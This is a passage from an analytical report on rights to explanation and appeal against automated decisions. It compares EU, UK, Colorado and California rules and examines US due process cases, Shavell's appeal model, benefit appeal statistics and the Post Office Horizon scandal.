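|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | That the organisation uses automated decisions | On request | Both | On request, with a right to contest |
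| EU AI Act | That a high-risk system is in use | On request: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Left to the GDPR | None of its own |
| EU Platform Work Directive | That the platform uses automated systems, and their main parameters | In writing for serious decisions | Mostly left to the GDPR | On request, with a reply within two weeks |
| UK GDPR | Information about the decision | On request: the logic involved | Both | On request, with a right to contest |
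| Colorado | Before use, and again within 30 days of an adverse decision | The tool's role; under the draft rules, also the principal reasons | Both, but no correction of scores or predictions | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| California | Before use | On request: how the system produced its output | Access; correction under the general privacy law | An appeal or an opt-out, with exceptions |

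These laws differ widely in which decisions they cover. The GDPR's Article 22, its British counterpart and California's rules apply only if no human is meaningfully involved. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's rules with Colorado's. In California, a company is exempt if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's law covers even tools that only guide or assist a decision, if they materially influence it. An employer whose recruiter reads each file alongside the software's score might therefore owe a rejected applicant nothing under California's rules but a full set of disclosures under Colorado's.

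Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk systems, including many of those used in lending, hiring and public benefits. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It doesn't entitle anyone to have the decision changed, so a person could learn exactly why she was refused and still have to seek a remedy under other laws.

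Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for this group. The postponement covers the sections that define high-risk systems and set out the related duties. Article 86 is in another chapter, so read literally it has applied since August 2026, though to a category whose definition isn't yet in effect. Anyone who invokes it before December 2027 will probably face a dispute over whether it applies yet.

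In the same month, the Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR so that organisations could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would permit more automated decisions but keep the rights to obtain human intervention and to contest a decision.

The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Its procedure is the most complete of the six. If a platform restricts, suspends or closes a worker's account, a human must make the decision, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can discuss the facts with a contact person who has the authority to respond, and can then request a review. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it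 or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it.

Britain has moved towards allowing challenge without much explanation. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, dropped the general prohibition on automated decisions and kept restrictions mainly for sensitive data. An organisation must give people information about a significant automated decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest it. Article 22C, which lists these safeguards, doesn't specify that the information must include reasons. But British law still includes the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling came after Britain left the EU, so British courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it.

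California goes furthest towards relying on appeals. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business must either let people opt out of automated decisions and use another process or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the result. People can also ask how the system used their information to generate its output. However, the appeal right doesn't apply to a tool that a business uses solely to assess whether applicants for a job or a course can perform, as long as the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Many rejected applicants would therefore have neither an opt-out nor an appeal.

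### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado passed one of the first broad American AI laws in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, before the original took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an official summary of the new law, lists the rights of anyone who receives an adverse decision. Within 30 days, the organisation must describe the tool's role in plain language. The person may then request their data, have factual errors corrected, and ask for "meaningful human review". The law firm Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* explains that this review requires a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence, must not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand its limitations and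 principal factors.

On its own, this is close to contestability without explanation. The person learns that a tool was used but not necessarily why it gave her that score, and someone reviews the evidence again. The reviewer has to know more about the system than the person does.

The state's attorney general must add detailed rules by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared in August. It would require organisations to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, specifically and accurately. An organisation would be in breach if it couldn't explain how the tool influenced the decision or used the person's data. The draft doesn't explicitly prohibit opaque models, but an organisation that couldn't explain its model could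 not lawfully use it to refuse anyone, even if it had a good appeals process.

The draft requires little detail. It accepts "credit score and length of employment" as a sufficiently specific reason, which is hardly more informative than the lenders' notices that Barocas and colleagues criticised. An organisation could generate such a list for almost any model, but it would have difficulty showing that the list was accurate, because attribution methods often disagree. The draft also makes an odd exception for trade secrets, which an organisation may withhold if it tells the person that it is doing so. A company that keeps some of its reasons secret might therefore comply, while one that doesn't know its reasons would not.

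The draft is more inventive about reviews. It matches the type of review to the type of mistake, much as Freiesleben and colleagues do:

- If the data were wrong, the organisation must correct them and make the decision again.
- If the tool malfunctioned, the organisation may repair it and run it again. If it can't repair the tool, a human must review the evidence de novo.
- If the tool lacked important information or the case was unusual, the reviewer would normally look at the person's own evidence.

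In one of the draft's examples, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its software predicts that she won't pay. The tenant finds that the company's data include lease violations that an investigation had cleared her of. The software can't take account of the investigation, so running it again wouldn't help, and the reviewer has to read her evidence. In another example, a shop's software turns down a customer for a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off, and confirms the refusal without looking at anything else.

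That customer might still have repaid, which would make the refusal normatively contestable in Freiesleben and colleagues' terms. The draft protects people well against bad data and broken software, but it does little for someone a properly working model has misjudged, unless she can point to something the model missed.

Other provisions in the draft would make reviews more useful. The reviewer may not use automated tools to help with the review and, if avoidable, should not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. The organisation must answer within 45 days and give reasons that address the person's evidence. Where possible, it must suspend the decision during the review. It may refuse a review that would not be commercially reasonable, but it has to prove this. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable if someone could suffer a severe and irreversible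 loss of a basic need such as housing.

A person wrongly denied a review can't sue under the act, though. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 must usually give the organisation 60 days to fix the problem first.

### The argument over the rules

The department published a revised draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, had warned in July that requests for human review of routine matters would overwhelm companies and leave fewer resources for people with serious complaints. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups complained at the hearing about the timetable and conflicts with existing laws.

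Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and any duty to comply. The attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", an offer that, as Crenshaw points out, is not binding. The complaint is reasonable because companies may see the final rules only a few weeks before they take effect.

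Crenshaw's objections to the substance are more mixed. The revised draft presumes that a tool influenced a decision if the decision maker looked at its output and then reached the same result. Crenshaw replies that a careful reviewer may simply agree with an accurate tool. That is true, but the draft lets a company rebut the presumption by showing that its reviewer independently considered substantial information. Putting the burden on the company makes sense because it has the records and the applicant doesn't.

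Crenshaw also wants companies to disclose the types of data behind a score but not the score itself, because people might use it to reconstruct the model. But one applicant's score reveals very little about a model. If Aisha knew that she had scored 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80, she could see how close she came. Disclosing large numbers of scores could be a real problem, but a company could deal with it by watching for organised requests.

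Crenshaw argues that for human review the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision, and that the draft goes too far beyond this. But the statutory definition, as Lathrop GPM summarises it, also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the system's output, so a rule that spells out how to do those things is not obviously an overreach. The ban on automated assistance is easier to question, because a reviewer might reasonably want software to find a document in a long file.

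Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. The privacy organisation EPIC commented jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. EPIC called the rules a positive step, but its lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment on explanation by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or the inference it drew. Thornhill also distinguishes the factors that produced a system's output from the institution's reasons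 for acting on it.

Requiring organisations to adopt reasons they can defend, and to decide cases on them, seems the most promising of the proposals for systems that nobody can explain. An employer with opaque software can still tell a rejected applicant that it required twelve months' experience and found four, provided that this was why it rejected her. But if the software ranked her low for reasons the employer can't identify, the employer would have to invent a reason or admit that it had none. The rule would therefore still restrict the use of opaque systems.

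### What would happen to a system nobody can explain

None of these laws lets an organisation offer an appeal and disclose nothing. California's rules and Colorado's statute without the August draft come closest to accepting an appeal as a substitute for an explanation. Both require some information about the tool, but they rely for much of their protection on a human who can overturn the result. *Loomis* accepted even less information because a judge was already making the decision. Britain probably belongs with California and Colorado, unless its courts follow *Dun & Bradstreet*.

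The GDPR, as the Court of Justice now interprets it, requires both an explanation and a way to contest the decision. An organisation with an opaque model might comply by providing accurate counterfactuals and a competent reviewer, though no ruling has yet established that this is enough. The Platform Work Directive also requires both. A platform would find it harder to comply with counterfactuals alone, because it must state its reasons for closing an account, but a human must make that decision and can give the reasons for it.

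The French rule would bar public bodies from letting a system that cannot be explained make decisions alone, and *Ligue des droits humains* makes such systems very hard to use for screening air passengers. Colorado's August draft would have much the same effect on private companies if the clause survives into the final rules. The Houston judge, by contrast, would have excluded a system that nobody could verify. A model that nobody can understand could still pass that test if an independent expert could rerun it on the right data and get the same score.

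For Aisha, an American applying for a mortgage, older law matters more. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and Colorado's draft would accept a lender's notice of those reasons in place of the statement it would otherwise require. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't identify those reasons accurately. On that view, her bank could not excuse a wrong or invented reason by offering her an appeal. Colorado's draft would also give her an appeal, but only if reviewing her application was commercially reasonable.

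## How do administrative appeals correct decisions?

The reviews that Colorado and the EU require will be new to many companies, but welfare agencies have handled large numbers of appeals for decades. Officials made nearly all of the original decisions, sometimes with software doing part of the work, so the results of these appeals can't show how often an AI system would be wrong. The appeal procedures are easier to apply to AI decisions, because a reviewer can decide a case afresh whether a person or an AI system made the original decision.

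### From refusal to court

Suppose Ruth, a warehouse worker, injures her back and applies for Social Security disability insurance, an American federal benefit for people whose health prevents them from working. A state office reviews her medical records and turns her down.

She first receives a notice, which must give the reasons for the decision and explain how to appeal. A bad notice can make every later stage useless. Michigan refused Walter Barry welfare assistance because a database wrongly listed him as wanted for a serious crime. The state's notices referred vaguely to a criminal-justice disqualification, and in *Barry v. Lyon* (2016) a federal appeals court held that they denied people due process. The computer scientist Bellovin, in *Contestability*, cites the case as proof that an agency can't defend a decision just by citing its computer's output.

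Ruth then has 60 days to ask for reconsideration. A different examiner and medical team in the same state office review her claim afresh, along with any new evidence she sends, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. They can replace the whole decision without finding a flaw in the first examiner's reasoning. But they apply the same rules to much the same paper file, so they usually reach the same result. Britain has a similar stage called mandatory reconsideration, in which another official of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reviews the case.

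If reconsideration fails, Ruth can have a hearing before an administrative law judge. These judges work for the Social Security Administration (SSA), but the agency may not tell them how to decide a case. In Britain the hearing is before the First-tier Tribunal, which is fully separate from the DWP. For some disability benefits, a judge sits with a doctor and someone with experience of disability.

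The hearing is de novo, so the judge can question Ruth, read new medical reports and make any decision the agency could have made. The hearing would take the same course however the examiner had reached the refusal. A British tribunal can even reduce an award when the claimant appealed for a higher one. It also has to judge the claimant's condition as it was on the date of the original decision, so a claimant whose condition has worsened since then needs to make a new claim.

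A de novo hearing therefore works for a decision that nobody can explain, as long as the law gives the judge a question to answer. Ruth's judge has to decide whether Ruth can do her old job or any other job that exists in significant numbers. If the law required only a high enough score, as a lender's rule might, the judge could do little more than correct Ruth's data.

If Ruth loses, she can ask the SSA's Appeals Council to review the decision and then go to a federal court. The court checks whether the hearing judge applied the law correctly and had substantial evidence, meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. If so, it must uphold the refusal, even if it would have believed Ruth. Reasoning matters a great deal at this stage, but the court reviews the hearing judge's reasoning, not the examiner's. If the judge ignored her surgeon's report without saying why, the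 court will often send the case back, even though a second judge might refuse her again.

British claimants can appeal from the First-tier Tribunal to the Upper Tribunal, but only on a point of law. Where no adequate appeal exists, they can apply for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether an official acted lawfully. Changing a decision this way is hard. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), the Upper Tribunal considered about 1,200 applications for judicial review in immigration cases between April and June 2026 and allowed 14% to proceed. Only 34 cases were decided at a full hearing, and 47% of those succeeded.

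Legality review works poorly for opaque systems. One common ground for striking down a decision is that the official relied on something irrelevant, and a court can't check this if nobody knows what the system relied on. This is a problem for people who can seek only judicial review, but not for those entitled to a de novo hearing, where the case is decided afresh.

### How much process is due

In the United States, two Supreme Court cases largely determine how much of this procedure the Constitution requires, and when.

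In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), welfare recipients challenged the way New York City stopped their payments. The city let them object in writing beforehand but offered a full hearing only afterwards. The US Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first and that payments had to continue in the meantime, because a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting to prove it. The city also had to disclose its evidence, let recipients speak and question witnesses, and provide an impartial decision maker who would give reasons.

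The Court required an oral hearing because many recipients could not write an effective objection or pay someone else to do it. As Bellovin stresses, the Court also thought that evidence could be wrong and that people could show the errors only if they saw the evidence. Neither argument depends on how the caseworker reached the decision.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set limits. George Eldridge had received disability benefits for about four years when the agency concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. He could see his file and reply in writing, but he would not get a hearing until after his payments had stopped. The Court found this sufficient, and told judges to weigh three factors:

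- the private interest at stake, including how much a person would suffer from a wrong decision;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

One can read this as a rough cost-benefit test. If a wrong decision costs a person V, a safeguard lowers the chance of one by Δp, and it costs C per case, the balance favours the safeguard when

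Δp × V > C.

If a hearing before payments stop would lower the chance of a mistake from 10% to 6%, and a mistake does $8,000 of harm, the hearing is worth up to 0.04 × $8,000 = $320 per case. The Court did not do this calculation, and judges rarely have the numbers for it.

Eldridge lost mainly on the first two factors. People did not have to be poor to receive disability benefits, so the Court assumed that recipients would often have other support. It also thought that medical reports were more reliable than the witness testimony on which welfare cases often turned, so a hearing would add less. The dissent pointed out that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and that his family had to sleep in one bed.

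The *Mathews* test could work against people affected by AI. The Court said that procedures should reflect the risk of error in the general run of cases, not rare exceptions. An agency could therefore use a model's good average accuracy to justify minimal procedures for everyone, including people with unusual cases that the model misjudges. But an agency that has never tested its model can say little about the test's second factor, which includes the risk of error.

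Congress later allowed people who lose Social Security disability benefits because the agency thinks they have recovered to keep receiving them until the hearing decision, if they ask within ten days. If they lose the appeal, they may have to repay the money. Ruth has never received the benefit, so she gets nothing while she waits, though she will get back pay if she wins.

### Reasons that are not causes

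Agencies must give reasons partly so that people can decide whether to appeal and what evidence to send. Reasons also let a court check that the agency followed the law, and having to write them may make officials more careful. None of these purposes requires officials to report their actual thought process.

The US Supreme Court made this explicit in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a dispute about charges at the Kansas City stockyards. Lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The Court said this should not have happened, because courts should no more examine an official's mental processes than a judge's. An official offers stated reasons as a legally sufficient justification for a decision, so the official's mood when making it is normally irrelevant.

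The justification still has to be the agency's own. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court judges a decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, so the agency's lawyers can't defend it later on better ones. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived.

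Appeals work even though nobody can give a faithful account of what happens in an examiner's brain, and in that respect opaque software is no worse than an opaque official. An agency could misuse this comparison, though. Suppose a model recommends refusing Ruth's claim and an official then writes three sensible paragraphs in support. If he has read the file and is prepared to defend those paragraphs, that usually meets the legal requirement. But if he would have written three equally sensible paragraphs for the opposite recommendation, they don't justify the refusal. The language model in *Biases in the Blind Spot* did something similar when it cited the same debt ratio both to refuse a loan and to approve it. A court would find this hard to detect in a single case, but a judge who decides Ruth's claim de novo doesn't need to.

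### Shavell's model

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains why a society might prefer appeals to reducing mistakes by taking more care over every first decision. People who lose often know whether the decision was wrong. If only those with good cases appeal, the second tribunal hears only the cases that need it and corrects mistakes at low cost.

In the model, a person appeals if the expected gain exceeds the cost:

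p × V > c,

where V is the amount at stake, c is the cost of appealing and p is the chance of reversal. The appeal tribunal isn't perfect, but it must be more likely to reverse wrong decisions than right ones.

Suppose $2,000 is at stake, an appeal costs $300, and the tribunal reverses 60% of wrong refusals and 10% of right ones. A wrongly refused person expects to gain 0.60 × 2,000 − 300 = $900 by appealing. A rightly refused person expects to lose $100, since 0.10 × 2,000 − 300 = −100, so only people who were wrongly refused appeal. If 200 of 1,000 refusals were wrong, the tribunal hears 200 cases and corrects 120 of them.

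When an appeal costs between $200 and $1,200, only the wrongly refused appeal. Below $200, everybody does. If the cost rises to $1,300, even the wrongly refused expect to lose $100, so nobody appeals and all 200 mistakes stand. The agency might then mistake the lack of appeals for satisfaction. The cost includes the dollar value of time, medical reports, stress and months without money, so an appeal with no fee can still be too expensive. Small benefits also get less protection than large ones, because a wrongly refused person with $400 at stake would expect to lose $60 on an appeal that costs $300.

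Another assumption of the model is that people can afford any appeal worth bringing. British benefit appeals are free, but many immigration appeals carry a fee. Between April and June 2026, 17% of the cases closed by the First-tier Tribunal's immigration chamber ended because the fee was unpaid, up from 9% a year earlier. Some of these people may have decided their case was weak, but others probably had a good case and couldn't afford the fee.

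### When people cannot tell whether they were wronged

Ruth knows how much her back hurts. Someone refused because of an opaque risk score may have no idea whether the score was right. Let q be the probability that such a person gives to having been wrongly refused. With $2,000 at stake, the expected gain from an appeal is

2,000 × (0.60q + 0.10(1 − q)) − 300 = 1,000q − 100,

so it is worth appealing if q is above 10%.

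If people know only that 20% of refusals are wrong, q is 20% for everyone. Each person expects to gain $100 by appealing, so all 1,000 appeal. The tribunal still corrects 120 wrong refusals, but it hears five times as many cases and also reverses 80 correct refusals. If instead only 5% of refusals are wrong, everyone expects to lose $50, so nobody appeals and the 50 people who were wrongly refused get no correction. In both cases, the tribunal can't infer anything from an appeal about whether the person was wrongly refused.

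People facing a real score would be somewhere in between, because they differ in confidence. But those who appeal might be the people who trust their own judgement or have a lawyer in the family, rather than the people who were wrongly refused. Giving people something that helps them tell wrong refusals from right ones can restore the sorting, even without a faithful explanation. Access to the data on file would do this for data errors, since Aisha's q would rise sharply if the bank's figures didn't match her own.

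Continued payments complicate the sorting. If people received another $500 while they appealed and never had to return it, someone who was rightly refused would gain $400 by appealing. The repayment rule discourages this, but it also frightens people who are right but can't be sure of winning.

Another puzzle in the model is that if only wronged people appeal, a tribunal could reverse every decision without reading the file, but then everybody would start appealing. Edward Schwartz criticised Shavell for assuming that judges infer nothing from the fact that someone has appealed. Shavell (1996) defends the assumption in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*. It seems reasonable for benefit appeals, since a judge who inferred that Ruth was disabled because she had appealed would not be doing the job. A more practical worry is that an agency may take less care over first decisions if it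 expects appeals to catch its mistakes.

### How often appeals succeed

In *Mathews*, the two sides cited reversal rates of 58.6% and 3.3% for the same benefit system. The higher rate covered only decisions that people had appealed after reconsideration, while the lower one was an overall rate. Current figures can also be either kind of rate, which makes them ambiguous.

The law firm Nick Ortiz Law has compiled the SSA's results for disability claims in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

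| Stage | Decisions | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial application | 2,246,542 | 36% |
| Reconsideration | 584,625 | 16% |
| Hearing | 277,740 | 50% |
| Appeals Council | 83,759 | 1% |
| Federal court | 13,587 | 1% |

The agency refused about 1.44 million initial claims and decided about 585,000 reconsiderations, which suggests an appeal rate of about 41%. Of those refused again, roughly 57% went on to a hearing. These rates are approximate because the claims decided at each stage in one year began in different years. Reconsiderations and hearings together produced about 232,000 awards, or 16 for every 100 initial refusals. The last two rows understate the role of the reviewers at those stages, who send many more cases back for a new decision than they approve themselves.

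Chronicle Legal, an unofficial site that uses SSA data, gives a higher success rate at hearings, 57.6% in the year to July 2026. The two sources probably count different cases. For instance, one may leave out cases that judges dismiss without deciding whether the person is disabled.

In Britain, tribunals decided for the claimant in 60% of the benefit cases they cleared at a hearing between April and June 2026, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*. The rate was 67% for Personal Independence Payment, which helps with the extra costs of a disability, and 45% for Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Only 65% of closed cases reached a decision at a hearing, so claimants won at a hearing in about 39% of all closed cases. In some of the others, the claimant withdrew or the Department for Work and Pensions changed its decision first.

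These statistics don't include the people who could have appealed but didn't, so they give no appeal rate. Around 2020, ministers told Parliament that claimants had appealed about 10% of PIP decisions and that tribunals had overturned about 5% of all PIP decisions. The much higher appeal rate for American disability benefits may reflect the larger sums involved and the lawyers who take these cases for a share of the back pay. By contrast, very few people appeal refusals by American health insurers.

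The share of appealed refusals that are overturned does not show what share of all refusals were wrong. In the worked example, the tribunal overturns 60% of appealed decisions whether 20% or 2% of all refusals were wrong, because only people who were wrongly refused appeal. Many people with good cases never appeal, so a 5% overturn figure does not mean that 95% of decisions were correct, as ministers tended to claim. Measuring the error rate requires reviewing a random sample of refusals, including those nobody contested.

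### What a hearing adds

A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first official misjudged the evidence available at the time. In a parliamentary answer on the website Parallel Parliament, the Ministry of Justice said that claimants may produce new evidence at the hearing, including their own testimony. In 2012, British judges began to record their main reasons for overturning refusals of an earlier disability benefit, and they most often chose persuasive oral evidence.

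PIP appeals show why talking to the claimant can matter. Claimants score points for difficulty with everyday tasks, and someone who can cook a simple meal only with a microwave gets two points. On the form, she might just write that she can cook. A panel can ask what she cooked last night, how long she stood and how she managed the heavy pan. These details were always relevant, but nobody had asked for them. A machine that read only the form would miss them too, even if people understood exactly how it worked.

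Success rates at oral hearings exaggerate the effect, since people with strong cases may be more willing to attend. New medical evidence creates a similar problem in the United States, where the judge can consider changes in someone's health since the first refusal. Ruth might win because her back has got worse. Some American judges allow far more claims than others, even though offices assign most cases roughly in rotation, so the result depends partly on which judge she gets.

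### The wait

The Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026) reports that the SSA announced in March 2026 that hearings took 265 days on average, the shortest time in two decades. AARP puts the average wait for an initial decision at about six and a half months. Ruth could therefore expect to wait well over a year, not counting reconsideration. The queue may be growing again. Allsup (2026), a company that represents claimants, quotes an SSA projection that pending hearings would rise from about 281,000 to 349,000 by the end of September 2026.

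Benefit appeals in Britain are taking longer. The average case that ended between April and June 2026 had taken 37 weeks, three more than a year earlier. New appeals had risen by 55%, to 46,000, while tribunals cleared 31,000. That left 129,000 open cases, about a year's work at the current pace. The Ministry of Justice thinks the count of open cases may be about 5,000 too high.

A long wait has the same effect as a higher cost of appeal in Shavell's model. It is hardest for people with no savings, the people disability benefits are meant for. AI could lengthen the wait by letting an agency refuse claims much faster than judges can hear appeals.

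### Who has to prove what

Even a fair hearing can fail if the tribunal gets its facts from the system in dispute. The burden of proof then matters, because whoever bears it loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Ruth has to prove that she is disabled, whereas in a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove guilt and the court decides everything afresh. Even with these protections, hundreds of British subpostmasters could not show that a computer was wrong.

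Subpostmasters run local Post Office branches, usually as independent business people, and their contracts made them liable for many shortfalls. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed more money than there was in the till, the Post Office often demanded the difference or prosecuted. The Law Gazette reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on Horizon evidence. Lee Castleton, who could not afford a lawyer, lost a civil case over a shortfall of about £26,000. The court ordered him to pay about £321,000 in costs, and he went bankrupt.

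In 2019, the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that Horizon had contained bugs that could create apparent shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

English law was once stricter about computer evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they used its output. According to GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*, in 1995 the Post Office told the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, that prosecutions would be difficult unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate. Parliament repealed section 69 in a 1999 act, with effect from 2000. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

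Green (2023) points out in *Computer says guilty* that courts need presumptions because even simple cases would become unmanageable without them. A prosecutor might, for example, have to prove that every phone in a case stored its text messages correctly. The presumption also looks easy to rebut. According to the barrister Mason in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, the threshold is low in principle, and once a defendant meets it, the prosecution must prove to the criminal standard that the evidence is reliable.

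The defendant needs some evidence of a fault, but the other side has the error logs. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* lists further obstacles, including cost, reluctance to disclose documents, and the limited technical knowledge of lawyers and judges. A subpostmaster could say that she had not taken the money and that the figures made no sense, but the Post Office thought a thief would say the same. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, argues that a black-box system makes the burden still harder to meet, because even a software expert may not be able to explain how it works. Australia's Robodebt scheme put welfare recipients in a similar position by making them disprove debts that software had calculated.

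It is less clear that the presumption caused the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, by a journalist who has followed the affair for years, notes that to the writer's knowledge nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the government has blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. The two explanations are fairly compatible. A presumption can shape a trial without anyone mentioning it, because the prosecution doesn't have to call a witness on whether the computer works. But proper disclosure of Horizon's known bugs would have given defendants a way to rebut it.

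Bringing back section 69 might not have helped much either, because the Post Office could easily have found someone to testify that Horizon was working. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills at a Marks & Spencer shop had been working.

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In early 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to change the rule through the Victims and Courts Bill. An amendment in February would have restored section 69. A revised version in March would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. The March version would have answered the objection about text messages, because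 they would usually have been admitted unchallenged.

Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that the amendment's sponsor, Baroness Chakrabarti, withdrew it on 10 March. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, had the impression that the minister meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. He also relayed the minister's finding that France, Germany and India set stricter conditions for computer evidence. The bill became law in May without the amendment, leaving the presumption in place.

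According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how a person harmed by a computer error would make her case without proper access to the system. New court rules could address this by requiring the operator to hand over error logs and records of known faults as soon as the defendant points to a specific discrepancy. Many subpostmasters could have pointed to one, because they had the cash and receipts in front of them.

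## What do affected people ask for, and what do they use?

An appeal corrects a wrong decision only if somebody brings it. Some researchers have used interviews and experiments, mostly about invented cases, to find out what would lead people to challenge AI decisions. Others have counted appeals against real decisions, though most of those decisions were made by people, alone or with some help from software. The two kinds of evidence are only partly comparable, since people may want a right to appeal that they would never use.

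### What people want from a challenge

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each read a fictional letter in which their own city accused them of renting illegally. The letter warned of a penalty of up to €21,750, gave them six weeks to object by phone, and mentioned that the city used an AI system to help investigate such cases.

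The researchers based the system on a real one that Amsterdam had designed. When a neighbour or rental platform reported an address, a random forest would estimate how likely the owner was to be renting it out illegally. The pandemic delayed the project, and the city had still not used the system by January 2024.

All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The researchers showed them a SHAP-style explanation, in which the street code added 3.87 to the risk score, an anonymous report added 2.5, and so on. This didn't satisfy them. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," said one. They wanted a justification, that is, which rule they had broken and what evidence the city had. A housing officer could tell them that without knowing why the random forest gave so much weight to street codes.

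Fewer of them wanted to know how the system worked. Those who knew little about AI mostly weren't interested, because they couldn't see how they would use the information in an appeal. People with technical backgrounds were more curious, especially about the data, but only those who had worked on fairness in AI thought they could use details of the model to make an argument.

It also depended on the accusation. Someone who had rented out a flat with a licence could send in the licence, but someone who had never rented it out would have nothing to send. Some participants began to question the system itself only when they imagined this second case. A justification may not be enough for such a person, who needs to know what raised the suspicion to answer it. A traveller wrongly flagged by screening software is in much the same position.

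Participants generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen and could handle unclear cases. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, because the city would know much more than they did. Some thought a group of people who had received similar letters would have a better chance of discrediting the system than one person would. Participants agreed that finding the AI's mistakes should not be their job. One suggested that the city's own staff should challenge the AI before sending anyone a letter, and a few wanted compensation for the time an appeal would take.

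All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and a few said that outside an interview they would not have looked at the information about the system. An agency that publishes such information can't count on even educated property owners facing a large fine to read it.

People who depend on public services often have less time and money for a dispute. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied how marginalised people in India and the United States follow up on decisions about public services. They found that people faced significant barriers to contesting a decision, and that intermediaries such as lawyers and non-profit workers helped them through these barriers. Karusala and colleagues call this help "accompaniment", a term from global health for open-ended support in dealing with a harmful system. They say agencies that use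 algorithms should do more of this work themselves, for example by preventing wrong denials and telling people about their legal defences.

A third party would have made the contest more equal for the property owners in the Amsterdam study. Somebody who can't read the notice or take a morning off work may not be able to appeal without a helper.

Other studies found that people want kinder treatment. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a qualitative study in four countries, reports that people thought algorithmic decisions lacked the flexibility and compassion they wanted. For *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues held nine workshops with 33 people from three groups that social media moderation had harmed: people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists. The participants designed ways for users like themselves to influence moderation, and their designs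 called for representation, better communication and compassion. Better communication could include explanations, but representation and compassion concern who decides and how they treat people.

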